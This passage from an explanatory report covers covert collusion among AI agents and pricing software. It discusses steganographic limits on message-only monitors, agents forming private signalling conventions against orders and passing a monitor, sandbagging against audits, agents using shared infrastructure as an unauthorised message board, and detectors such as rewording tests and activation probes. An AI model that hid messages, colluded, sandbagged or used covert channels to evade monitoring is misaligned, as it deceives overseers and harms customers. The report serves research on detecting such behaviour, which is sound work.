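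This limit applies to every message-only monitor, meaning one that sees the messages but not how the recipient acts on them. A more intelligent reader or a faster computer doesn't help, because the messages contain no difference to find.

These assumptions are demanding, however, because the distributions have to match given everything the monitor knows, including the date, earlier messages and surrounding events. TransCanada's price endings, for example, looked unremarkable until someone sorted them by date. After sorting, 86.5 percent fitted the pattern, compared with 7 percent expected by chance. That gives a *D* of about 2.3 bits per offer, so someone who knew the pattern could have detected it from a handful of offers.

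The sender also needs a good idea of what innocent messages look like, and those messages must vary enough to hide a secret. Cachin proves that secure schemes exist only for innocent messages that meet certain conditions. The sender and receiver must share something the monitor lacks, such as a key or a private convention. These schemes also assume that the monitor only reads. A monitor that rewrites messages, or watches what the sender and receiver do next, may still learn something.

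The market codes were far from this limit. Rivals had to be able to guess what the codes meant, so no secret protected them from anyone else. A bid ending in 378 also stood out among bids ending in 000. Investigators' success with these codes is therefore weak evidence that reading messages would expose hidden communication between AI agents that share a secret.

AI agents have more room to hide a message because they write in ordinary language, which offers many ways to phrase the same thing. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that modern generative models make it increasingly practical to hide messages without a detectable change in distribution. But in early 2026 they described language models' own skills at this as only nascent.

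### Comparing two readers

Cachin's measure requires the distribution of innocent messages. Nobody has that distribution for the reasoning an AI model writes before it answers, because an overseer collecting innocent examples would first have to know which ones were innocent. Anwar and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at what readers can do with a message.

The steganographic gap measures how much more a message helps a Receiver, which knows the code, than a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. An auditor gives both models the same task, with and without the message, scores the results, and subtracts the Sentinel's improvement from the Receiver's. If the gap is positive, the message contains something useful that the Receiver can extract and the Sentinel can't.

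In one experiment, models had to track a series of coin flips, and researchers trained some of them to reason in code words. Seeing the coded reasoning raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel that knew half the code words improved by 37 points, which leaves a gap of 15 points, or 29 percent of the Receiver's improvement. The gap was 92 percent of that improvement when the Sentinel knew none of the code words.

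By this definition, US West's message was hidden only from readers who lacked the market list or hadn't followed the bidding for Rochester. An auditor who had the list and had followed the bidding could have used the digits as well as McLeod could, so the gap would have been zero.

A message can get past a monitor even when there is no gap between what the trained model and an untrained one can learn from it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its own summary. In the training data, the right answer was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones, but the researchers penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to write negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants. From these summaries, the trained model and an untrained one both predicted the decision with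 88 percent accuracy. A reader who looked at the tone could have noticed the pattern, but a monitor searching for mentions of nationality would have found none.

A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide anything either. The Sentinel may be a worse reader, or the Receiver may know something useful for unrelated reasons, as ATCO did when it picked out Capital Power's offers in Alberta. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several Sentinels of different abilities. If the gap remains with very capable ones, a hidden message becomes more likely. Denamganaï separately objects that the gap measures what a reader could extract from a message when asked, and the real partner may never have acted on that information.

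The auditor also has to choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some reasoning about maths problems but left the numbers intact. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the problem, because the numbers were enough, but large when the task was to spot remarks about being tested. Likewise, an auditor who had asked only what US West would pay for Waterloo would have found nothing important in the last three digits of its bid.

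Timing also matters, because a recipient that stores a message and acts on it after the test ends will show no gap. A recipient that suspects a test could also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult. Ignoring the message completely would look suspicious, so the recipient would have to match the Sentinel's performance, and the auditor can keep the Sentinel's identity secret.

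The comparison also requires an auditor who can show both readers the same message and safely observe what they do. The FCC could not have rerun the auction to see how McLeod would have responded to a bid of $313,000 for Waterloo. An overseer with an AI agent's logs and access to the model can run that kind of test.

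## Pricing software and AI sellers that coordinate without a code

Comparing what two readers learn from a message helps only if there is a message. The owners of the two petrol stations at the crossroads sent none, because each watched the other's price sign. Software can now monitor competitors' prices, and evidence from real petrol stations suggests that margins rise when competing stations all use it.

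### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public list shows which stations bought it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) infers adoption from each station's behaviour. The paper tests for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in features that software would probably alter, such as how often a station changes its price. Most of the breaks came around the time the software spread, which suggests that the test detected adoption.

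Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an owner may buy software when local competition is already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters. When headquarters signs up, all the brand's stations become more likely to adopt, including those where nothing local has changed.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only for stations with a local competitor. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software and rose by 28 percent when both did. A 28 percent rise would take a margin of 8 cents a litre to slightly more than 10.

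The increase in margins seems to depend on how the two stations' prices respond to each other, since the pattern rules out some simpler explanations. If the software only estimated what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have had higher margins too. If it only cut costs, one adopter should have been enough to raise margins.

The study can't show what the software was doing. It may have learned to avoid price wars, or it may just have matched price cuts so quickly that nobody gained by cutting. Two stations may also have bought from the same supplier. And a brand may change its pricing strategy at the same time as it buys pricing software, which would make the software's effect hard to isolate.

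### Two language models set prices

Researchers can see much more in a simulated market, where they control what each seller knows. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two agents built on GPT-4 competed for 300 periods. In each period, the agents set their prices at the same time, then each saw both prices and its own sales and profit. They couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was an AI or how customers would respond to prices.

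Each unit cost 1 to make. If the sellers charged *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first one sold

*q*₁ = 100 × *w*₁ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 1), where *w* = exp[(2 − *p*) / 0.25].

A lower price gives a seller a larger *w* and so a larger share of customers. The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Under ordinary competition, both sellers would charge 1.47 and earn about 22 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 on each product. But if one seller drops to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.92, it earns about 41 and the rival only about 20, so each seller has a strong short-term reason to undercut the other.

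Fish and colleagues used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore different strategies. The first also told it not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second told it that it could try risky or aggressive options, and that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned cooperation, punishment or price wars.

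Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. The second version's prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The first version's prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the maximum.

The gap complicates any attempt to regulate instructions, because the first version sounds like ordinary business advice. When the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more, agents with either version said yes every time, so the gap wasn't caused by some agents not knowing this.

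A third version told agents to prefer profit now over profit later, which in theory should make undercutting more attractive. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as with the second version. The agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

The same thing happened in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed bids up to about its full value. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 percent.

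### What the agents wrote down

The agents sent no messages, but they wrote plans for their own later use, which a monitor could read. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found only 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of those came from the version of the instructions that produced higher prices.

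To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. Across 3,024 of these tests, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, or about 4 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain both results, since the researchers did so in both cases and prices moved in opposite directions. The written plans therefore had a fairly small influence on prices.

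The prices themselves showed only weak signs of punishment. A rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed in the next period by a cut of about 0.01 with the first version of the instructions and about 0.002 with the second. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with rewards and punishments, but responses this small would hardly make undercutting unprofitable. The agents may have kept prices high because they expected a harsher response than they would have got.

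Asking a model about collusion is not a useful test either. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it said no.

### Sellers that could send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested how messages between sellers affect collusion. In their simulated market, five sellers posted asking prices and five buyers posted bids over 30 rounds. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In one condition, each seller could message all the other sellers once a round. In the other, sellers saw only the bids, asking prices and trades. The researchers ran ten sessions of each condition, with GPT-4.1 playing every role.

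When sellers could send messages, they consistently asked for more than $90, which the researchers treated as the competitive price, and their asking prices moved closer together over time. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. Another language model rated the sellers' private reasoning as showing more signs of coordination when they could send messages.

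The effect on actual trades is less clear.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% interval for price | $88.06 to $92.87 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
| Total seller profit | $450.60 | $612.82 |
| 95% interval for profit | $380.92 to $521.33 | $385.01 to $919.44 |

The intervals overlap for both measures, but on average sellers with messages earned more per trade and less in total, so they must have sold fewer lots. A successful cartel would expect to earn more in total, so this looks like an attempt to collude that put buyers off.

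The researchers also chose the $90 benchmark only as the midpoint of the possible prices. Every seller has the same cost and every buyer the same value, so all five pairs could trade profitably at any price between $80 and $100, and competition would not push them towards $90 in particular. The comparison between the two conditions is therefore better evidence than the distance of either price from $90.

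Agrawal and colleagues also had an overseer model read the sellers' messages. If it found clear collusion, the sellers could send only a few characters at a time from then on. The average trade price fell to $86.24, although some sellers kept trying to coordinate with very short symbols. But monitoring made almost no difference when the sellers' instructions also included a threat from the chief executive to shut them down if profit margins fell. The average price was then $96.16 with the overseer and $96.26 without it. Researchers have since used the same auction to test detectors of hidden communication.

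### Newer models and mixed markets

Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in a newer model, GPT-5.2, when they repeated their GPT-4 experiment in February 2026 with the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, both well above the competitive price of 1.47. Average profit was 27.19, a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

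Real competitors may not all use the same model, data or instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested several such differences, mostly with a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents with the same information settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level. That gap fell to 10 percent when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. With five patient sellers it was 3 percent, but with three sellers it was 36 percent. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely lowered prices.

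The data-access result depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, two patient agents priced 57 percent above the competitive level, and they still priced 42 percent above it when one could not see the other's prices.

Instructing two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion pushed their prices to 29 percent below the competitive level. But a firm has little reason to add an instruction that cuts its profits, and an outsider may not be able to check whether it did. The result may also not carry over to other markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which forbidding collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it but outside enforcement did.

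Lee's own experiment put four sellers in a market much like the one Fish and colleagues used, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and couldn't communicate. Each type of market ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The profit column below uses a scale where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit. The last column counts the sellers' written notes across all of the experiment's markets, including mixed ones.

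| Model used by all four sellers | Average price | Profit above competitive level | Notes mentioning collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0.1% |

A monitor that searched these notes for talk of collusion would have been badly misled. DeepSeek sellers mentioned collusion most but had the lowest prices when they competed among themselves, while GPT sellers almost never mentioned it and their customers paid the most. The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying and profits fell below the competitive level, so they weren't running a successful cartel.

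High prices in this experiment also didn't depend much on punishment. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers cut their price only 22 percent of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Claude sellers 18 percent. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, which looks more like a failure to search for a better price than like collusion.

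Mixing models did not reliably lower prices or profits. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92 percent of the possible extra profit, more than markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers. Markets with one seller from each company reached only 2 percent. On average, the difference between mixed and single-model markets was small enough to be due to chance. Requiring competitors to use different models could therefore help or hurt, depending on which models they chose.

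The software around the model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that chose one price each period from a full history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and periodically chose how likely they were to charge each price, moved towards the competitive level when they played each other. An auditor who checked only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

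Language models may also just be bad at finding competitive prices. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) used three models from 2026 to repeat a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers with different values and costs, which gave a single competitive price of $2.00 with six trades a round. Smith's human traders averaged $2.03 in the fifth round. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged $2.24, GPT-5.4 averaged $1.82, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini came closest of the three models at $2.13.

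The errors went in both directions, whereas collusion among sellers would only push prices up. Struski and colleagues conclude that high prices between AI sellers are harder to attribute to collusion than standard theory suggests. This criticism applies less to Fish and colleagues, who first tested GPT-4 as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs, so it was able to look for a profitable price. The criticism applies more to Gemini sellers that stayed at 3.00.

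Customers pay too much whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Breaking up an understanding between sellers won't help if each one would have got stuck at a bad price anyway.

### RealPage and shared data

Competition authorities have had more success against software that pools rivals' private information. RealPage, a US company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private lease data and that it used the data to recommend rents to all of them.

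The landlords didn't have to contact each other for this to work. Suppose one landlord signs new leases at $2,000 a month and reports this only to the software, which then recommends that a nearby competitor charge $1,990. The competitor has benefited from information it never saw and that the first landlord would not normally publish. The government treated the landlords' sharing of data through a common supplier as the unlawful agreement, so it didn't need to find a code.

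Under the settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate current rents. It may train its models on such data only when the data is at least a year old. This delay serves the same purpose as in Alberta and in the FCC's auctions. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

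*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* presents its data-access experiment as support for the theory behind the RealPage case, but the support is limited. The experiment hid one seller's past prices from its rival but still let that seller see the rival's, while the settlement removes a shared pool of private data from everyone. Landlords could still track each other's advertised rents, as agents in most of these experiments tracked each other's prices.

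Renters brought their own cases. In July, their lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced proposed settlements totalling $359.9 million. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported in November that a federal court had approved them. Strupp also cited a legal expert who thought the settlements were not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing.

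Some states have also pursued RealPage and its customers. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reported that one large landlord agreed to pay $7 million in penalties. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, RealPage argued that its federal settlement left the states with nothing to sue over, and the states asked the court to reject that argument. As with the airlines and the spectrum bidders, these settlements leave the main legal question undecided at trial.

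### New state laws and the European position

California and New York have passed laws specifically on shared pricing software. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The data doesn't have to be private. Using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

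New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to rented homes. It targets software that collects rental data from several owners, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents with such software can break the law without speaking to another landlord.

Under European law, unlawful contact between competitors can also take place through shared software. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the system. The European Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. The court also held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency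 had read it.

That test is difficult to apply to an AI agent. An agency's manager either read the message or didn't, but an agent may process a competitor's message that no employee ever sees. The European Commission considers a firm responsible for its pricing algorithm, as it would be for an employee, which suggests that the firm could still be liable. It is less clear what the firm would have to do to distance itself from a message it didn't know about.

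### Whether learned behaviour counts as agreement

Two agents that separately learn to keep prices high, like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment, would probably not break US or European cartel law. They see only each other's prices, and both legal systems let a firm adapt to what its competitors charge. California's law wouldn't obviously change this. Two shops that used the same AI model and fed it each other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

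Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC used against Valassis and U-Haul, doesn't require an agreement, so it might cover more cases. But a price that an agent chose by trial and error contains no invitation to collude, unless a court treats the price itself as one.

The answer could change if people at the firms knew what the software would do. Suppose a shop owner picks a pricing agent because the shop across the street uses it and the supplier promises that prices will stabilise. An investigator could then look at the owner's emails and the supplier's advertising instead of the agents' behaviour. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning that choosing software on this kind of understanding is a red flag.

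US prosecutors have also signalled that ignorance will be a weak defence. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Department of Justice, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company can't claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This was a speech about compliance, not a ruling, and prosecutors must still prove an agreement.

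Assigning blame by conduct could also penalize the sellers that lead prices up but miss the ones that profit most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers did the most to keep prices high, but DeepSeek and Claude sellers earned more by pricing a few cents below them.

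## Experiments that test detectors of hidden communication between AI agents

Most of the pricing agents in these experiments sent no messages, so a monitor had no code to find. Agents that exchange messages can sometimes develop a private convention without anyone giving them one. If the messages look innocent, an overseer has to examine other evidence, such as the agents' joint behaviour, the recipient's reaction or the activity inside the models.

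### Whether current models develop private conventions

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in a simulated security incident. One agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and had been told to keep this confidential. It sent a second agent short updates about a public report. The second agent worked for a customer and had to choose which connection to block. After each round, both agents learned whether the choice was right.

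Over ten games of 60 rounds, pairs of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from guessing (25 percent correct by chance) to choosing correctly 98.8 percent of the time, although nobody had given them a code or suggested using one. A monitor that compared each update with the public report approved all the final updates. A receiver without the history of earlier rounds got only 26 percent right from the same updates, close to chance.

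The ability varied a lot between models. Sol was the receiver in every game. Terra, a second OpenAI model, did almost as well as Sol at sending, but when a third, Luna, was the sender, the receiver did no better than chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three games out of ten. The monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages.

These agents were not told to signal, but they had a reason to, because the pair scored only when the receiver chose correctly. The experiment shows that some models can develop a convention when it raises their score, even against explicit orders, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary work. That is still a large advance on early 2026, when Anwar and colleagues described models' ability to hide messages as only nascent. In a 2025 experiment by Mathew and colleagues, which Dineen and colleagues cite, collusion emerged while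 separate models kept rewriting the agents' instructions, whereas Sol's instructions stayed the same throughout.

Agents may not need a code if they can find a channel that nobody watches. Dineen and colleagues point to a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents working on separate tasks used shared infrastructure as an unauthorised message board. The channel was covert but did not use steganography, and an overseer who read only the agents' official messages would have missed it.

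### Comparing a partner with an outsider

The receiver that lost its history suggests a way to look for a private convention. A coded message should affect a recipient that knows the code more than one that doesn't. Denamganaï used this idea to build a test called Partner–Outsider Positive Listening.

The test uses the logs of a finished run. An auditor takes the prompt that the suspected partner received in one round and makes a second version in which the speaker's message is reworded but means the same thing. The auditor runs the partner's model several times on each version, then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model in the same role. The outsider gets the public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.

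Rewording the message should change only the partner's behaviour if the exact wording carries an instruction, and should make little difference to either the partner or the outsider if the message is innocent.

For a listener *L*, let *P*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* after the original message and *P*′(*a*) the probability after the reworded one. The listener's reaction to wording is

*R*(*L*) = average of ½ Σ |*P*(*a*) − *P*′(*a*)|,

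where the sum covers all possible actions and the average covers all the rounds tested. The result of the test is the gap, *R*(partner) − *R*(outsider).

Suppose the partner lowers its price 80 percent of the time after the original message and 20 percent of the time after the reworded one, and otherwise holds it. Its reaction is ½ (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. If the outsider raises its price 90 percent of the time after the original and 85 percent of the time after the reworded one, and otherwise holds it, its reaction is 0.05. The gap is 0.55.

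Language models also vary their answers to identical prompts, and this variation would look like a reaction. Denamganaï therefore ran the original message twice, measured how much the two sets of replies differed, and subtracted that difference from each listener's score.

### Results in five kinds of market

Denamganaï used the auction that Agrawal and colleagues built, with three sellers, three buyers and ten trading hours. All the traders ran on the same model, DeepSeek v4-flash. One seller in the suspected pair sent short scripted remarks about the market. In the markets with a code, the first letter of a remark signalled whether the partner should hold or lower its price. Each remark had two versions with the same meaning, one starting with each letter.

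There were ten markets of each kind. The last two rows of the table split the hours from one kind of market, in which the speaker used the code and also stated an intention in plain words. The last column shows how many of the ten markets a monitor flagged after reading every seller's messages.

| Market | Gap | 95% interval | Markets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 | −0.086 to 0.042 | 9 |
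| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 | −0.126 to 0.095 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.100 | −0.224 to 0.000 | 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.590 | 0.411 to 0.748 | 6 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.480 | 0.317 to 0.640 | 9 |
| Code, stated intention disagrees | 0.525 | 0.298 to 0.737 | 9 |

The gap was large whenever the pair had a code and roughly zero otherwise. In an earlier run, the gap with the code alone was 0.615, all from the partner's reaction, as the outsider's was 0.000. That outsider didn't know the partner's previous price, which might have explained the difference. Denamganaï repeated the test with an outsider that did know it and got the 0.590 in the table.

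A zero gap would mean little if the outsider ignored every message. In the markets with an openly stated intention, the outsider's reaction to what the speaker said was barely detectable, with a score of 0.052 and an interval from 0.003 to 0.104. The outsider raised its price 89 percent of the time, which left little room for a reaction to show. When Denamganaï instead compared each listener's prices with its own usual price, the outsider's reaction to the stated intention was clearer, at 0.137, and the gap with the code alone was still 0.635.

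In a check of the replays, the most common replayed action matched the logged one in 84 percent of the earlier tests and 92 percent of the later ones. An AI judge found that the rewording had kept the meaning in all 80 of the earlier cases and 151 of the 160 later ones. This check on meaning is weaker than it looks because the same model did the rewording and the judging. In its own test as a judge, the model recognised 81 percent of pairs with the same meaning, barely above the 80 percent minimum.

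The message-only monitors, which ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, did badly. One read only the scripted speaker's messages and answered "no" in all 50 markets. It could not have distinguished the coded markets from those with a shared bonus and neutral messages, because the same script produced the messages in both. The other read every seller's messages. It flagged 44 of the 50 markets, including 9 of the 10 without collusion, and never named the suspected pair.

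Some of those nine alarms may have been correct, though. "No collusion" here means that nobody told the sellers to collude, and the unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors, which could well bring an antitrust case against real competitors. The monitor may have flagged a real problem, but it did not help find the code.

### What the test would miss

Denamganaï's speaker followed a script, so the experiment shows that the test can detect a partner obeying a known code, but not that it would find a code that agents had developed themselves. The partner learned the code from its instructions, and neither agent knew about the test or tried to defeat it. All the traders ran on one model in one kind of market. The gaps are averages over ten markets, so they don't measure how often the test would wrongly flag an individual pair.

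Rewording also can't remove a code that depends on what the speaker chooses to say. Denamganaï proves that if both listeners respond only to a message's meaning, the gap is zero whatever the pair is doing. In the spectrum auctions, rounding US West's $313,378 bid to $313,000 would have removed the reference to Rochester and left an ordinary bid for Waterloo. But rounding would not have hidden T-Mobile's retaliation in 2006, because the message was the choice to bid on Columbia at all.

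This gap in coverage may matter in practice. In the security experiment, rewording disrupted a convention that a pair had already formed. But when Dineen and colleagues had another copy of Sol rewrite every update, starting in the first round, all three pairs they tested still learned to communicate. Denamganaï's test would probably miss a convention that forms despite constant rewording.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of outsider. Denamganaï's outsider sees the public history, so it might learn a convention that the pair had worked out in public, which would shrink the gap. It also runs on the same model as the partner. In some of Dineen and colleagues' tests, copies of Sol separately gave certain messages the same meanings before exchanging any, so an outsider built on Sol could share those expectations. Denamganaï suggests trying several outsiders, including a model from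 another company, to find out whether a convention comes from the history, the model or a private arrangement.

### How the test compares with Alberta

Brown and colleagues asked a similar question about Alberta's power companies when they tested whether rivals responded to particular firms' offers. They couldn't change an offer and rerun the hour, so they compared different hours and adjusted for other conditions.

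TransCanada's new high prices tended to be lower after Capital Power's one-dollar steps had appeared, but TransCanada may have been responding to the expensive offers that usually came with the steps. A replay avoids this problem because an auditor could keep the seven blocks between $936 and $942, space them unevenly, and see whether TransCanada still reacted.

Alberta also had no true outsider to compare with ATCO. ATCO could recognise Capital Power's offers far more reliably than other rivals could, but it differed from those rivals in many other ways, including its power stations and pricing habits. In tests of AI agents, a fresh copy of an agent can serve as the outsider because it can match the partner in almost everything except the partner's private information.

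The Alberta evidence has a different advantage because real companies chose those offers with their own money at stake and without a researcher's instructions. It could also reveal reactions to the content of an offer, which the rewording test ignores by design. But a company that learns from a rival's offer may then look the same as one that obeys a signal in it.

### Judging agents by their joint actions

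An overseer can also check whether some agents did suspiciously well, without examining how they communicated. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for auditing agents that are supposed to cooperate on tasks such as assigning software jobs, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings.

The researchers set the rewards for each task, so they can calculate an agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If each member could have earned 1 more point and each of the other agents 3 more, the advantage is 2.

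Brown and Eckert calculated almost the same thing when they estimated the profits that Alberta's power companies had missed. But a power company looked suspicious if it missed profits, whereas a coalition in Colosseum looks suspicious if it misses less than the agents around it.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, giving two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the models compared with runs without the channel. An AI judge read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5, and its score rose by at least a point in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, both measures rose in 15 models.

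Nakamura and colleagues treat the difference between 11 and two as a sign of hidden collusion. This is weak evidence because any increase in advantage counted, however small. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would still rise for 11 or more of the 19 models about one time in three. Luck would produce the result for pairs with instructions much less often, about one time in a hundred.

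The private messages can also have an innocent explanation. In one example, an agent suggested that the pair avoid duplicating work. An extra channel may simply help two agents coordinate better, and Nakamura and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. The channel carried ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show agents inventing a code.

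Agents' actions can still reveal what overall performance hides. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without reducing the total reward. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies often succeeded. The system as a whole performed about as well as usual, so an overseer who checked only the total reward would have seen no problem.

Colosseum requires the auditor to know what each agent could have earned from every alternative choice, and to know in advance which agents to treat as a coalition. It also produces scores rather than alarms, so its results don't give a false-alarm rate.

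### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions in which two of four agents had secret instructions to steer the vote. The probe scores each agent, and a separate rule combines these into a group score. One rule subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

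They then tried the probes on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to its partner through table talk. The agents had instructions to do this but made up a new signal for each of 20 games. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen colluding group above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On each of four models, the best method scored at least 0.99. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples of collusion, caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

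Performance was much worse in other new settings, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the best method on Llama 3.1 70B caught 38 percent of the colluding groups. That figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs to compare with, so a single false alarm would have meant a false alarm rate of almost 3 percent.

Rose and colleagues also tested probes on collusion that nobody had requested. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough information to check it properly. At least one agent's behaviour counted as collusive in 229 of 480 rounds, but the agents said so in their written reasons in only two of those rounds. The best probe method scored 0.73, and three of the five methods did no better than chance. It is unclear whether these agents were colluding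 or just judging badly.

A probe may do well in the committee task by detecting the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself, because every colluder in the training data had received that instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

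Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe with the refusers included, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying they had declined. Removing the instruction and the private messages from the prompts lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.61, so the probe had mostly been detecting the prompt's contents rather than the agent's decision.

The same distinction mattered in the spectrum auction. High Plains received and understood Mercury's coded threats, then reported them to the FCC. A detector that reacts to the presence of a message would have flagged High Plains as well as any company that cooperated with the scheme.

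Mohsin and Rahman gave a group of agents identical instructions that left the choice to them, in order to detect the decision itself. A probe trained on who joined and who refused still scored 0.73 without the instruction. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, however, the best version of the probe caught only 45 percent of attempts, and training it on more examples didn't help.

Probes still have an advantage when the public messages contain little evidence. In 57 percent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the better probe caught 86 percent of all attempts. A classifier given every member's public position in every round caught 5 percent. An AI judge reading the same discussions caught 25 percent, presumably because it used something besides the positions, such as tone. Mohsin and Rahman are therefore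 wrong to treat 5 percent as an upper bound for anyone who reads the public record.

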